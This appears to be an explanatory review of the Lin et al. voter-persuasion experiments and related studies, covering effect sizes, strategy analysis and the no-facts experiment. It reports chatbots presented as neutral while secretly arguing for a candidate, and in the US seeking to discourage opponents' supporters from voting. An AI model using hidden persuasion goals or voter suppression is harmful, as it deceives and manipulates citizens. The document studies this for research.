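# Facts and evidence as the driver of chatbot persuasion in the Lin et al. voter studies

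## The four experiments and how far they moved voters

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran four experiments on political persuasion by chatbots, published in *Nature* in December 2025 as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the experiments, 6,455 people in the United States, Canada and Poland exchanged a few messages with a large language model that argued for one side of an election or ballot measure. Opinions moved toward the side the model argued for in all four experiments.

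The researchers attribute the conversations' effect to facts and evidence, meaning that the models backed their side with specific claims presented as fact, including some that were false. In their replies to the journal's referees, which *Nature* released as the peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, they credit the models with "politely providing relevant facts and evidence" and reject the idea that the models are skilled manipulators. David Rand, one of the two senior authors, likewise said in remarks carried by AIhub that the models persuade "by providing many factual claims that support their side." The main support for this explanation is that the effect fell by more than half in Canada and Poland when the researchers forbade the models to use facts. The explanation is surprising because, according to a large literature on politically motivated reasoning,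 partisans discount facts that go against their existing views.

### How a conversation ran

Participants in the US experiment first gave a candidate preference score from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). The Canadian and Polish experiments followed the same pattern. Canada's scale ran from Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, to Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, and Poland's ran from the centrist Rafał Trzaskowski to the right-wing Karol Nawrocki. Participants also rated how likely they were to vote.

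All the Canadians and Poles, and half of the Americans, then picked the policy issue that mattered most to them from a list (19 issues in the US). They wrote one short answer explaining why the issue mattered and another covering how the candidates differed on it and whether they themselves agreed with the candidates. The other half of the Americans did the same for a personal trait, such as integrity or competence.

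Under the standard prompt, those two answers became the opening message of the chat. The model also received hidden instructions that listed the person's intended vote, preference score, likelihood of voting and chosen issue, and named a randomly assigned candidate to promote. Lin and colleagues told the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based, to use compelling arguments and analogies, to address concerns, and to start by acknowledging the person's views. In one reply to an American who cared about judicial appointments, the model named the three justices Trump had put on the Supreme Court and argued from that record.

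In the same reply, the model also said it would explore why the person's vote might not affect the outcome, because in the US it had a second goal of raising turnout among its own candidate's supporters and lowering it among the opponent's. The researchers dropped the goal of lowering turnout in Canada and Poland, where the model either encouraged voting or didn't discuss it.

Three rounds of messages followed. Participants' first messages were short, averaging about 32 words in the US, 24 in Canada and 15 in Poland. The authors put the conversation at around eight minutes, while Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, give six. Afterwards participants rated the candidates again on the same scale.

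### What participants knew about the AI

The researchers told people that they would be talking with an "advanced AI" about topics from earlier in the survey, and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They asked for open and honest answers, promised confidentiality, and described the AI as "neutral and non-judgemental" without naming the model. They disclosed only in the debriefing that they had instructed it to persuade. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them, which does not fit these instructions. Many people presumably worked it out, though, once the model began praising one candidate.

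Describing the chatbot as "neutral" may have made it more persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a separate experiment in which ChatGPT tried over three rounds to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. A campaign that openly ran its own chatbot might therefore get smaller effects than these. The label cannot explain why one version of the chatbot persuaded people more than another within an experiment, since everyone heard the same description.

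### Effects on candidate preference

The US participants were 1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents from two online survey panels, Prolific and CloudResearch Connect. They talked to a chatbot that combined GPT-4o with web search through Perplexity. One component decided whether to search, a second ran the search, and a third wrote the reply. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT, DeepSeek or Llama in Canada, and to GPT or DeepSeek in Poland. They found no significant difference in persuasiveness between models. The Polish estimate is imprecise, however, putting DeepSeek ahead by 3.7 points with an interval from 2.5 points in GPT's favour to 10 points in DeepSeek's.

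The main result in each country is the persuasion effect. This is the average difference in final scores between people whose chatbot argued for one candidate and people with the same starting score whose chatbot argued for the opponent.

| Election | When | Participants | Participants who met the standard prompt | Persuasion effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential | 22 August to 5 September 2024 | 2,306 | 2,306 | 2.88 points (2.02 to 3.74) |
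| Canadian federal | Before the 2025 election | 1,530 | 766 | 10.05 points (7.52 to 12.57) |
| Polish presidential | Before the first round, 18 May 2025 | 2,118 | 523 | 9.94 points (6.68 to 13.20) |

A 95% confidence interval shows the uncertainty from studying a limited sample. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. None of the three intervals is close to zero. The Canadian and Polish figures include only some of the participants in those experiments, because the rest talked to chatbots with altered prompts.

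None of these three experiments included a control group that had a neutral conversation or no conversation, so the effect is the difference between two groups that chatbots pushed in opposite directions. If the two chatbots were equally effective, a gap of 10 points means each moved people roughly 5 points. The changes from before to after the chat are consistent with this. In Canada, the pro-Carney chatbot moved people 4.55 points toward Carney and the pro-Poilievre chatbot moved them 5.15 points toward Poilievre. The Polish figures were 5.24 and 5.17. Without a control group, though, nobody can fully separate each chatbot's effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

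By the same arithmetic, the US gap of 2.88 points comes to about 1.4 points per chatbot. Press accounts often give a larger number. Bailey and Torres, for example, report that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. That figure is for people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. They had the most room to move, whereas most of the candidate's supporters started at or very near the end of the scale. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), who also refereed the Lin et al. paper, likewise judges the US effect larger than that of the average political advertisement. Lin et al. were more cautious in the peer review file, conceding that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, especially in the US.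 Rand told Scientific American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect."

Lin and colleagues contacted the Americans again an average of 41 days later, and 1,936 responded. For every point a person had moved during the chat, about a third of a point remained (0.34, interval 0.23 to 0.44). This estimate tracks individuals and is correlational. In a simpler comparison of the two randomly assigned groups, the remaining gap was 26% of the original and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the smaller effect and smaller sample at follow-up, which is reasonable, but the persistence is still less certain than the immediate shift.

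During review, Vargiu and Nai objected that the scale forces a contrast between two people, so a score of 50 could mean equal liking, equal dislike or indifference. They asked whether this contrast might inflate the effect. The researchers replied with a second measure based on how participants said they would vote that day, with third parties and abstention among the options. Americans who met the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.06 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who met the pro-Trump one. The equivalent figures were 8.43 points for Carney, 9.81 for Poilievre, 9.48 for Trzaskowski and 6.25 for Nawrocki. These figures still measure only stated intentions, and the researchers debriefed participants before election day to avoid influencing real votes.

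### Why the American effect was smaller

The Canadian and Polish effects are about three and a half times as large as the American one. Lin et al. suggest, as one potential explanation, that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so a few more facts made less difference. This fits their view that the chatbots persuade by providing information, which should work least well on people who already have it. But no experiment varied how much people knew beforehand.

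The experiments also differed in design. Half of the American conversations were about personality, and those moved people less. The published regression implies a gap of about 3.8 points for policy conversations and 1.9 for personality conversations. Restricting the comparison to policy conversations therefore narrows the difference between the experiments only slightly. One referee suggested political polarization and the number of competing parties as other possible reasons, and the data cannot rule out either.

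### The Massachusetts ballot measure

The fourth experiment took place in the week before the November 2024 election and concerned a policy, Massachusetts Ballot Question 4, which proposed legalizing and regulating psychedelic substances. The 501 participants rated their support from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes) and explained their reasons in writing. The model received that explanation as the first message.

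Here the researchers designed around the problem of people with no room to move. Someone who starts at 5 out of 100 can hardly become more opposed, so a chatbot arguing for "no" would seem to fail whatever its skill. Lin and colleagues therefore split the sample by starting position:

- The 99 strong opponents, who started below 20, met either a chatbot arguing for "yes" or a control chatbot.
- The 209 strong supporters, who started above 80, met either a chatbot arguing for "no" or the control.
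- The other 193 had room in both directions, and met a chatbot arguing for "yes" or one arguing for "no".

The control chatbot tried to convince people that cats are better than dogs. This is a better comparison than no chat at all, because both groups talked with an AI that was trying to persuade them. Any effect of a persuasive chat that doesn't depend on its subject therefore applied to both groups.

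For the political chats, the researchers told the model to tailor its arguments to the person's own reasoning so as to be "maximally persuasive", in plain language and ideally in under 200 words. They did not require it to use facts, and they did not test a version with any strategy removed. The experiment can therefore show how far a chatbot moves opinion on a policy question, but it cannot separate the effects of tailoring, information and argumentative effort, because the chats combined all three.

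The ballot measure chatbots shifted voters' views by a large amount. Strong opponents who talked with the "yes" chatbot finished 14.85 points more favourable than those who talked about cats. Strong supporters who talked with the "no" chatbot finished 5.57 points less favourable than their control group. Among everyone else, the two chatbots left people 22.73 points apart. Only this last figure compares opposing chatbots, as the candidate results do, and halving it gives about 11 points each way. That somewhat overstates the ballot measure effect relative to the candidate results, because the group excludes people with extreme starting views and the candidate experiments included them. The opponents' shift looks nearly three times the supporters', but with only 99 opponents its interval is wide and overlaps the supporters'.

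Lin and colleagues also asked about related drug policies. The table gives the effects in points, with 95% intervals. Positive numbers mean more support for legalization, except in the last row, which is about whether states or the federal government should decide.

| Attitude | Strong opponents: "yes" chatbot against control | Strong supporters: "no" chatbot against control | The rest: "yes" chatbot against "no" chatbot |
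|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot Question 4 | +14.85 (6.04 to 23.66) | −5.57 (−8.87 to −2.26) | +22.73 (17.00 to 28.46) |
| Legalizing psychedelics | +17.18 (8.79 to 25.57) | −5.14 (−8.68 to −1.60) | +16.12 (10.42 to 21.83) |
| Legalizing drugs in general | +7.57 (0.26 to 14.88) | −4.08 (−8.04 to −0.12) | +8.86 (4.47 to 13.24) |
| Legalizing synthetic drugs | +3.11 (−1.34 to 7.55) | −2.98 (−6.86 to 0.90) | +5.29 (1.35 to 9.23) |
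| Legalizing cannabis | −1.35 (−7.14 to 4.45) | +1.68 (−0.58 to 3.95) | +2.65 (−0.83 to 6.12) |
| State or federal control | +0.83 (−6.40 to 8.06) | −1.21 (−5.33 to 2.91) | +0.01 (−4.39 to 4.41) |

Among strong opponents and strong supporters, all or nearly all of the change carried over to attitudes toward psychedelics in general. Among the rest, about 70% did. Attitudes toward drugs in general moved less, by about half the original shift among strong opponents, three quarters among strong supporters and two fifths among the rest. The results on drugs in general for strong opponents and strong supporters are borderline, and they miss the paper's significance threshold after correction for the number of tests. Opinions on cannabis, which Massachusetts had already legalized, did not measurably change in any group. This unevenness is evidence against the explanation that participants were simply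 trying to please the chatbot by giving more liberal or stricter answers, because they would probably have shifted their answers on cannabis as well.

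## Which persuasive strategies the models used

To find out what made the chatbots persuasive, Lin and colleagues had two language models grade each conversation from the candidate experiments against a list of 27 persuasive strategies. They then checked which strategies were associated with larger shifts in opinion.

### The list and the scoring

Part of the list came from *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (2024), by Hewitt and colleagues, which collected strategies that academics have studied and campaigns have used. It identified 30 strategies, according to the replies to referees in the *Peer Review File*. Lin and colleagues dropped 15 that concerned who delivers the message (here always an AI), how it was produced, or specific issues such as COVID-19. They also described the persuasion task to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, asked what strategies it would use, and kept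 16 of its 18 suggestions. They rejected gradual persuasion over many meetings, for example, because three rounds of messages left no time for it. Four strategies appeared in both sets (facts and evidence, politeness, stirring anger and stirring enthusiasm), so the combined list had 27.

The supplement does not sort its sample messages by strategy, but these examples fit the definitions:

| Strategy | Meaning | Example |
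|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | Supporting a position with data and specific facts | A pro-Trump message described a proposed 25% minimum tax that would cover unsold investments, and worked out a bill of $18.75 million on a $75 million gain |
| Personalization | Fitting the message to the listener's details and concerns | A pro-Harris message told someone worried about open borders that her support for legal immigration matched their own view of the process |
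| Storytelling | Making a policy vivid through narratives or personal stories | A pro-Trump message about education used the story of Diana Reyes to show the benefits of his policies |
| Pre-emptive counterargument | Raising a likely objection and answering it | A pro-Trump message granted that his judicial appointments were contentious, then presented them as proof that he could make tough decisions |
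| Contrast | Praising one candidate while criticizing the other | A pro-Harris message set her plan to strengthen the Affordable Care Act against Trump's support for repealing it |
| Explicit call to vote | Telling the listener directly whom to vote for | A pro-Nawrocki message urged a Polish participant to vote for someone able to keep his promises |

The list also includes harsher tactics, such as stirring anger, calling the opponent names and being pushy (defined in the coding scheme as using "aggressive and explicit directives").

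GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 separately scored each conversation on each strategy, giving 0 if the strategy was absent, 0.5 if the chatbot used it to some extent and 1 if it was prominent. The researchers averaged the two scores. They measured accuracy separately, so a conversation full of specific but false claims could still score highly on facts and evidence. GPT-4o had also written the chatbot's replies in the US experiment, so one of the two scores there came from the model being rated. The supplement compares the fact-checking model's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers, but it doesn't compare the strategy scores with human ratings.

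To relate the scores to persuasion, the researchers used lasso regression, a method that predicts an outcome from many variables and discards the less useful ones. It chooses the coefficients β that minimize

Σ(actual change − predicted change)² + λ Σ|β|

Here the change is the difference between a participant's candidate preference scores before and after the chat. The first term measures prediction error. The second penalizes large coefficients and pushes those of weak predictors to exactly zero. The researchers chose the penalty's weight, λ, by repeatedly fitting the model to nine tenths of the data and testing it on the remaining tenth. The model included 35 predictors: the 27 strategies, the accuracy of the chatbot's statements, and seven controls built from the candidate promoted, the type of topic and the participant's starting score.

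When two predictors are correlated, a lasso can keep one and drop the other, so a strategy with a coefficient of zero may still matter. The overlap here was moderate, with correlations between strategies of at most 0.57.

### What the models did and what went with persuasion

The models were usually polite, relied heavily on facts and evidence, and tailored their replies to the participant. They rarely stirred anger, called anyone names or applied pressure. Vargiu and Nai report in their commentary on the results that giving factual information was among the strongest predictors of success. Answering objections in advance, appealing to emotion and explicitly calling for a vote were less common and less persuasive.

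In the US, personalization also strongly predicted persuasion. The *Peer Review File* specifies that this meant responding to a person's particular beliefs and concerns rather than appealing to their values or identity. Storytelling did not predict persuasion. In Canada and Poland, personalization was not strongly correlated with persuasion under the standard prompt, even though the chatbots persuaded people much more there than in the US.

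This difference between countries changed the paper's main explanation for why the chatbots worked. In the first manuscript, which covered only the two American experiments, the researchers emphasized polite, personalized arguments. They then added Canada and Poland, including experiments in which they forbade the models to use facts or to personalize, and made facts and evidence the main explanation. One referee noticed the change and asked for more justification of the prompt behind it.

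The regression also provides little evidence about strategies whose use hardly varied. If very few conversations contained anger, there are almost none to compare with the rest, so anger might work well or badly. Most conversations were very polite, which leaves few less polite ones for comparison. The researchers leave the effect of politeness to future work.

### Why the correlations cannot settle the cause

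In the US experiment, Lin and colleagues did not randomly assign the chatbots' strategies, so what participants wrote helped shape which strategies the models used. An open-minded person might ask how a candidate's health plan would work, get a detailed answer and warm to the candidate. A committed opponent might send a one-line dismissal, get a vaguer answer and not change their mind. Facts would then correlate with persuasion even if they had no effect, because the first person's openness led to both the detailed answer and the change of mind. The same problem applies to personalization, since people who write freely about their worries give the model more to respond to and may also be more willing to listen.

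The researchers recognized this problem in one case. They removed "address objections", another of o1's suggestions, because a model can only answer objections that a participant raises, and people who raise many are probably harder to persuade. That was sensible, but the same argument applies, less strongly, to much of the list.

The analysis was also post hoc, meaning the researchers had not committed to it before collecting the data. This gave them more freedom to choose methods and predictors than they had in their preregistered tests, and in their final replies to the referees they call the strategy results less certain for that reason. The first referee had objected that observing which strategies the models used provides only correlational evidence, and had asked for experiments that randomly assigned different strategy prompts. In response, the researchers ran the experiments that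 forbade particular strategies.

Vargiu and Nai, who refereed the paper, called the list of strategies "a bit like a hodgepodge" and said it mixed content with tone. For example, a pre-emptive counterargument is a matter of content, and a speaker can make one politely or rudely. They noted that at least five of the strategies were about civility or its absence, and also asked whether metaphors counted as storytelling. The researchers agreed that the list mixed content with tone and said they had preferred to include too much rather than too little. After the revisions, Vargiu and Nai still found the list broad but accepted it as a description.

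A message can be both factual and polite, so the two aren't rival explanations, and the regression splits civility across several overlapping items, which makes its overall contribution hard to estimate. A better list of strategies could fix this, but few outsiders can test one because the transcripts aren't public. The researchers have published the prompts, quantitative data and analysis code, which lets others rerun the regressions, but most can't regrade the conversations. The transcripts are withheld because someone could use them to train more persuasive models, which is a reasonable precaution. The researchers consider requests for access case by case, based on the applicant's credentials, purpose and commitment to limiting misuse.

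### Policy against character

One comparison in the US experiment did use random assignment, with 1,163 people assigned to discuss a policy issue and 1,143 to discuss a personal trait. The policy conversations were more persuasive by about 1.9 points (95% interval roughly 0.1 to 3.6).

The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The difference remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, which the researchers added at a referee's request. But it shrank to about 1.6 points, with an interval that just included zero, when they excluded 65 people who had failed an attention check. They also found no significant difference between policy and character conversations in how people said they would vote.

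Conversations about policy persuaded voters more than conversations about character, as one would expect if facts persuade, because a model can cite more specifics about a policy than about a trait such as integrity. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of facts, though. Character conversations also contained factual claims, and one chatbot cited Trump's tax reforms and focus on job creation as proof of his competence. Policy messages were also more accurate on average, and people may hold firmer opinions about a famous candidate's character than about the details of a platform. After finding this larger effect for policy, the researchers used only policy conversations in Canada and Poland.

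### Whether the models only followed instructions

Playing devil's advocate, Vargiu and Nai also suggested that the analysis of strategies may show only that the models followed instructions well, since the prompt had told them to be respectful and fact-based and to tailor their replies.

Lin and colleagues tested this in Poland with the non-specific condition, in which 538 people talked to a chatbot that had a shorter prompt. This prompt named the candidate to promote and gave the participant's details, but left out the standard prompt's advice on tone, facts and analogies.

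The models were still very polite, and they still used many facts and personalized a good deal. The only substantial difference was that they told fewer stories, whereas the standard prompt had encouraged storytelling.

The shorter prompt did not ask for politeness, so the models' politeness presumably came from their ordinary training. The evidence that they used facts without being told to is slightly weaker, because the prompt still asked for an "informative" conversation. The evidence on personalization is weaker still. The researchers call this a condition with no instructions on how to persuade, but the prompt told the models to tailor their responses to the participant's preferences and background. One reply repeated the hidden data, telling a participant that their "89/100 chance of voting" showed how well they understood the importance of the choice.

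Persuasion did not differ significantly either. The effect was 1.82 points smaller than the standard prompt's 9.94 points, with a 95% interval from 6.31 points smaller to 2.68 points larger. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of more than half of the effect to a modest gain.

The *Peer Review File* makes a stronger case for equality with a Bayes factor of 23.8, meaning that the data were 23.8 times as probable if the prompts were equally persuasive as if they differed. A Bayes factor depends heavily on how large a difference is assumed to be plausible. This one matches a common approximation, √n × exp(−t²/2), where n is the 1,061 people in the two conditions and t is 0.79, the estimate divided by its standard error. Using that approximation amounts to assuming that, if the prompts differed at all, they could easily differ by dozens of points. That is implausible when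 the whole effect is about 10 points. If the assumed gaps are around 5 points instead, the same data favour equality by only about two to one.

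## Removing facts and evidence from the conversation

The strongest test in the paper is the "knock-out" experiment, in which Lin and colleagues told the model not to use one strategy and measured how much less persuasive it became. They preregistered the comparison and, in both Canada and Poland, randomly assigned some participants to a chatbot told not to use facts. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of the strategy scores.

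The researchers chose Canada and Poland because both held prominent national elections soon after *Nature* invited a revision, and because team members knew those countries. The design came from research on conspiracy theories. Thomas Costello, who co-wrote the voter paper, had worked on experiments in which GPT-4 talked people out of conspiracy beliefs. According to the peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the model became ineffective at this under a "No Evidence" prompt, which the researchers adapted for voters.

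### The two prompts

The no-facts prompt kept much of the standard prompt, including the participant's survey answers, the respectful tone and the encouragement to use analogies. It left out the words "fact-based" and "informative", the request for compelling arguments, and the instruction to address concerns and counter arguments. It told the model to keep things general and avoid specific facts about the candidate's qualifications or policies. It also banned "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" and any other persuasion based on reasons. It described the model as part of an ethically approved study of persuasion without factual argument, and repeated the ban on facts twice.

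In the sample messages, the model under the standard prompt told an American worried about immigration that Harris would use advanced technology at the border, which could target drug trafficking at points of entry better than physical barriers alone. Under the no-facts prompt, it told a Canadian worried about living standards that Carney was like a seasoned captain steering a ship through "turbulent waters", and then like a skilled gardener tending the economy.

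A reader could check the message about Harris against her platform, but the one about Carney contains little to check. It still mentions his "proven track record" and expertise, without saying what he had done. The two samples illustrate the two styles but are not a matched comparison, because they come from different elections and the Canadian participant already favoured Carney.

### How much persuasion the ban removed

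The chatbots lost 59% of their persuasion effect in Canada and 78% in Poland.

| | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Effect with the standard prompt | 10.05 points | 9.94 points |
| Reduction under the no-facts prompt (95% interval) | 5.88 (2.46 to 9.31) | 7.74 (3.71 to 11.77) |
| Effect that remained (approximate 95% interval) | 4.17 (1.9 to 6.5) | 2.20 (−0.2 to 4.6) |
| Share of the effect lost | 59% | 78% |

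The intervals for the remaining effects can be calculated from the published standard errors. Because each prompt was tested on different people, the standard error of the remaining effect is √(SE of the reduction² − SE of the standard effect²), or about 1.2 points in both countries.

The evidence that removing facts made the chatbot less persuasive is strong, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. In Canada, it could be anything from a quarter of the standard effect to nearly all of it. The reduction looks larger in Poland, but the intervals for the two countries overlap so much that the difference isn't good evidence that facts mattered more there.

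Without facts, three of the four chatbots still moved people toward their candidate, by 1.90 to 2.51 points from before to after the chat. The pro-Nawrocki chatbot's shift fell from 5.17 points with facts to 0.40 without them, which is indistinguishable from zero. Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.29 points toward Trzaskowski after talking to it. Lin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot caused this, but it is hard to be sure without a control group. People who start near the end of a scale have more room to drift back than to go further, and the researchers use this explanation for a drop in voting likelihood among Poles who started at 100%.

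The results for how people said they would vote are less consistent. Poland's presidential election has two rounds, so the researchers asked about both. The table shows how many percentage points each candidate's chatbot added to that candidate's stated vote, compared with the rival's chatbot.

| Stated vote | Effect with the standard prompt | Change under the no-facts prompt (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
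| Carney | 8.43 | −4.07 (−8.63 to 0.48) |
| Poilievre | 9.81 | −6.90 (−10.96 to −2.85) |
| Trzaskowski, first round | 9.48 | −2.77 (−8.86 to 3.32) |
| Nawrocki, first round | 6.25 | −4.38 (−9.31 to 0.56) |
| Trzaskowski, runoff | 11.37 | −5.72 (−12.06 to 0.62) |
| Nawrocki, runoff | 13.25 | −7.73 (−14.46 to −0.99) |

All six estimates are negative, but only Poilievre's remains significant after correction for the number of tests. The estimates also aren't independent, because the same people answered several of the questions. In the first-round Polish results, the interval for Trzaskowski runs from a loss of nearly the whole effect to a gain of about a third, which is too wide to support Lin and colleagues' suggestion that the prompts didn't differ in their effect on votes. The experiment was probably too small to detect a difference in votes, since a choice between candidates is a coarser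 measure than a 100-point scale.

### What the models did instead

According to the strategy scores, the models almost stopped using facts and evidence. They told more stories, built more rapport, tried harder to stir enthusiasm, and linked their candidate to things people already liked. They also made far fewer pre-emptive counterarguments and relied much less on cognitive elaboration, the researchers' term for using questions and evidence to make people think an issue through.

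The ban on facts may have been less effective than these scores suggest. The researchers' accuracy analysis for Canada contains 2,978 ratings from standard conversations and 1,497 from no-facts conversations, with almost the same number of people in each group. The no-facts chatbot was evidently still making claims that a fact-checking model could rate, though some may have been as vague as Carney's "proven track record". If it did state real facts, the experiment understates how much they matter.

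The chatbot still persuaded some participants when it was told not to use facts and evidence, clearly in Canada and less certainly in Poland. The effect in Canada was 4.17 points, larger than the 2.88 points for the standard chatbot in the US, which could use facts. Warm generalities may persuade people who have no strong view of a candidate. Some participants may also have treated a supposedly neutral AI's support for one side as a reason to favour it, or have guessed what answer the researchers wanted. None of these explanations would account for why the chatbot was less persuasive without facts.

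### Which part of the ban mattered

The third referee called the no-facts prompt "extremely lobotomizing" and confusing even for a human. The prompt instructed the model to focus on a candidate's qualifications but not to use specific facts about them. The referee wondered what an unspecific fact would be, whether the absence of fact meant opinion or random words, and whether the real contrast was between concrete and abstract language. The referee also asked to see what the model wrote.

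In the peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers replied that they had meant to suppress "rationality-based persuasion cues", including counterevidence as well as facts. They added the sample messages and argued that the model was still "producing meaningful outputs and actually making arguments". The referee accepted the revision.

The sample messages are fluent and on topic, which settles the worry about random words. But they don't show which part of the ban reduced persuasion, because the prompt banned specific facts, reasoned argument and replies to objections all at once. A chatbot that could reason freely but cite no specifics might have kept much of its effect, and so might one that could cite facts but not answer objections. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that specific, reasoned argument persuades better than pleasant generalities,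 which is broader than the claim that facts persuade.

Another possibility, raised by Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, is that forbidding a model to use facts might make its writing worse in general, and therefore less persuasive whatever it contains. The Polish experiment gives some evidence against this. The prompt that forbade personalization contained an equally emphatic ban and the same notice about a research study, yet persuasion did not fall significantly. An emphatic ban is therefore probably not enough on its own to make a chatbot much less persuasive. However, an instruction not to think critically is stranger than one not to personalize, and could harm the writing more.

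A better test would ban specifics, reasoning and rebuttals separately. The researchers suggest refining the prompts so that each removes only the strategy it targets, and using statistical methods that could separate the effects of strategies that change together.

### Politically motivated reasoning

Lin and colleagues also think their results are "starkly inconsistent" with theories of politically motivated reasoning, which imply that unwelcome facts should do little to persuade partisans. They note that the chatbots relied heavily on facts and were most persuasive with people who opposed the candidate the chatbot was promoting.

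This is good evidence against the strong version of the theory, in which unwelcome facts have almost no effect. Under that version, partisans should protect attitudes like candidate preference, yet their preferences shifted. The results count less against a milder version, in which people accept unwelcome facts but give them less weight than welcome ones. Testing the milder version would require comparing how far equally good evidence moves each side. In these studies, opponents may have moved further because they had more room on the scale.

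The researchers suggest that the chatbots' civility may also have helped them persuade opposing voters, but nobody tested the same facts without it. The US experiment had no condition without facts, so there is no causal evidence about the effect of facts in the US, where the chatbots had the most trouble changing minds.

Participants also may not have weighed the evidence at all. A message full of specifics can look well supported to someone who never examines them, so facts could persuade partisans without the careful reasoning that the researchers have in mind.

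### Asking for more facts

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, December 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and others also tested the role of information, by telling models to use more of it. Across three experiments, participants talked with one of 19 models, and the researchers compared eight persuasive strategies. Chen and colleagues report that the prompt telling the model to persuade with information did best, beating a plain request to persuade by 2.26 percentage points.

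That gain is much smaller than the losses in Canada and Poland. The two results are compatible because models already use plenty of facts without being told to, so asking for more has less effect than a ban that removes most of them.

Chen and colleagues then tried the same information prompt on newer models and found no overall advantage. They ran one study in August 2025 with 12,988 people and another in November with 6,157. The chatbots argued about raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and about in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took the side it argued for, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

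| Model | Study | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | August | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | August | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | November | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | November | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | November | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less persuasive. The evidence is stronger for GPT's decline. The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with their margins of error, while GPT-4.1's drop of 4.4 points is hard to attribute to chance. GPT-5's drop is twice as large, though less precisely measured, and took it from the most persuasive model in the November study to the least.

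Their analysis of 4,790 conversations gives a possible reason. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. The most persuasive were those in which the chatbot suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain prompt. These are correlations, with the same weakness as Lin and colleagues' strategy scores, because a chatbot may well suggest actions mainly to people who are already persuaded.

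The models also made factual claims under the plain prompt, mixed with appeals to moral values, so these results don't show that facts are useless. They do suggest that a model can use too many. If GPT-5 replaced its moral appeals and calls to action with more statistics, the statistics may have been less useful than what they replaced.

### Slowing the AI to human speed

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reduced the amount of information without forbidding any kind of argument. They had found that AI was more persuasive on British policy questions than elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly.

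The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. In the same study, some participants talked to an AI limited to roughly the debaters' original length and speed. This AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI was about 4 points more persuasive than both.

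The limits cut the AI's fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its effect fell by about 30%, from roughly 14 points to under 10. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, and their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

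This fits well with the Canadian and Polish results, and it avoids the objection that a chatbot barred from using facts is impaired in other ways, because the slower AI could still reason and cite any evidence. But slowing the AI also changed several things at once. Shorter messages left less room for everything, including empathy and replies to objections, and participants had more time to think of counterarguments while they waited. Hackenburg and colleagues found, however, that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count when they analysed the two together.

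The number of claims doesn't explain the coached debaters' persuasiveness very well. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies fewer than five afterwards, yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made 12. They also became only 1.0 point more persuasive after coaching (−0.5 to 2.5), which is not a significant improvement. People can evidently make up for having fewer facts, perhaps by choosing better ones or by connecting with the other person in ways that counting claims doesn't measure.

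The study also doesn't establish why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a person cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, as one would expect if people weren't checking them.

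Opinions that people form without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, so Hackenburg and colleagues ran a follow-up survey in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, to check for faster fading. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, so there was no sign that its faster, denser messages persuaded people less deeply.

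## Personalization and manipulation as rival explanations

Besides supplying facts, the chatbots tailored their arguments to each person and pursued a goal that the researchers had hidden from participants. Either feature could explain some of the persuasion effect.

### The case for personalization

In the peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the first referee cited several decades of research suggesting that messages persuade better when they match the listener's values, identity or personality. A language model can do this easily, because it can write a new message for every listener.

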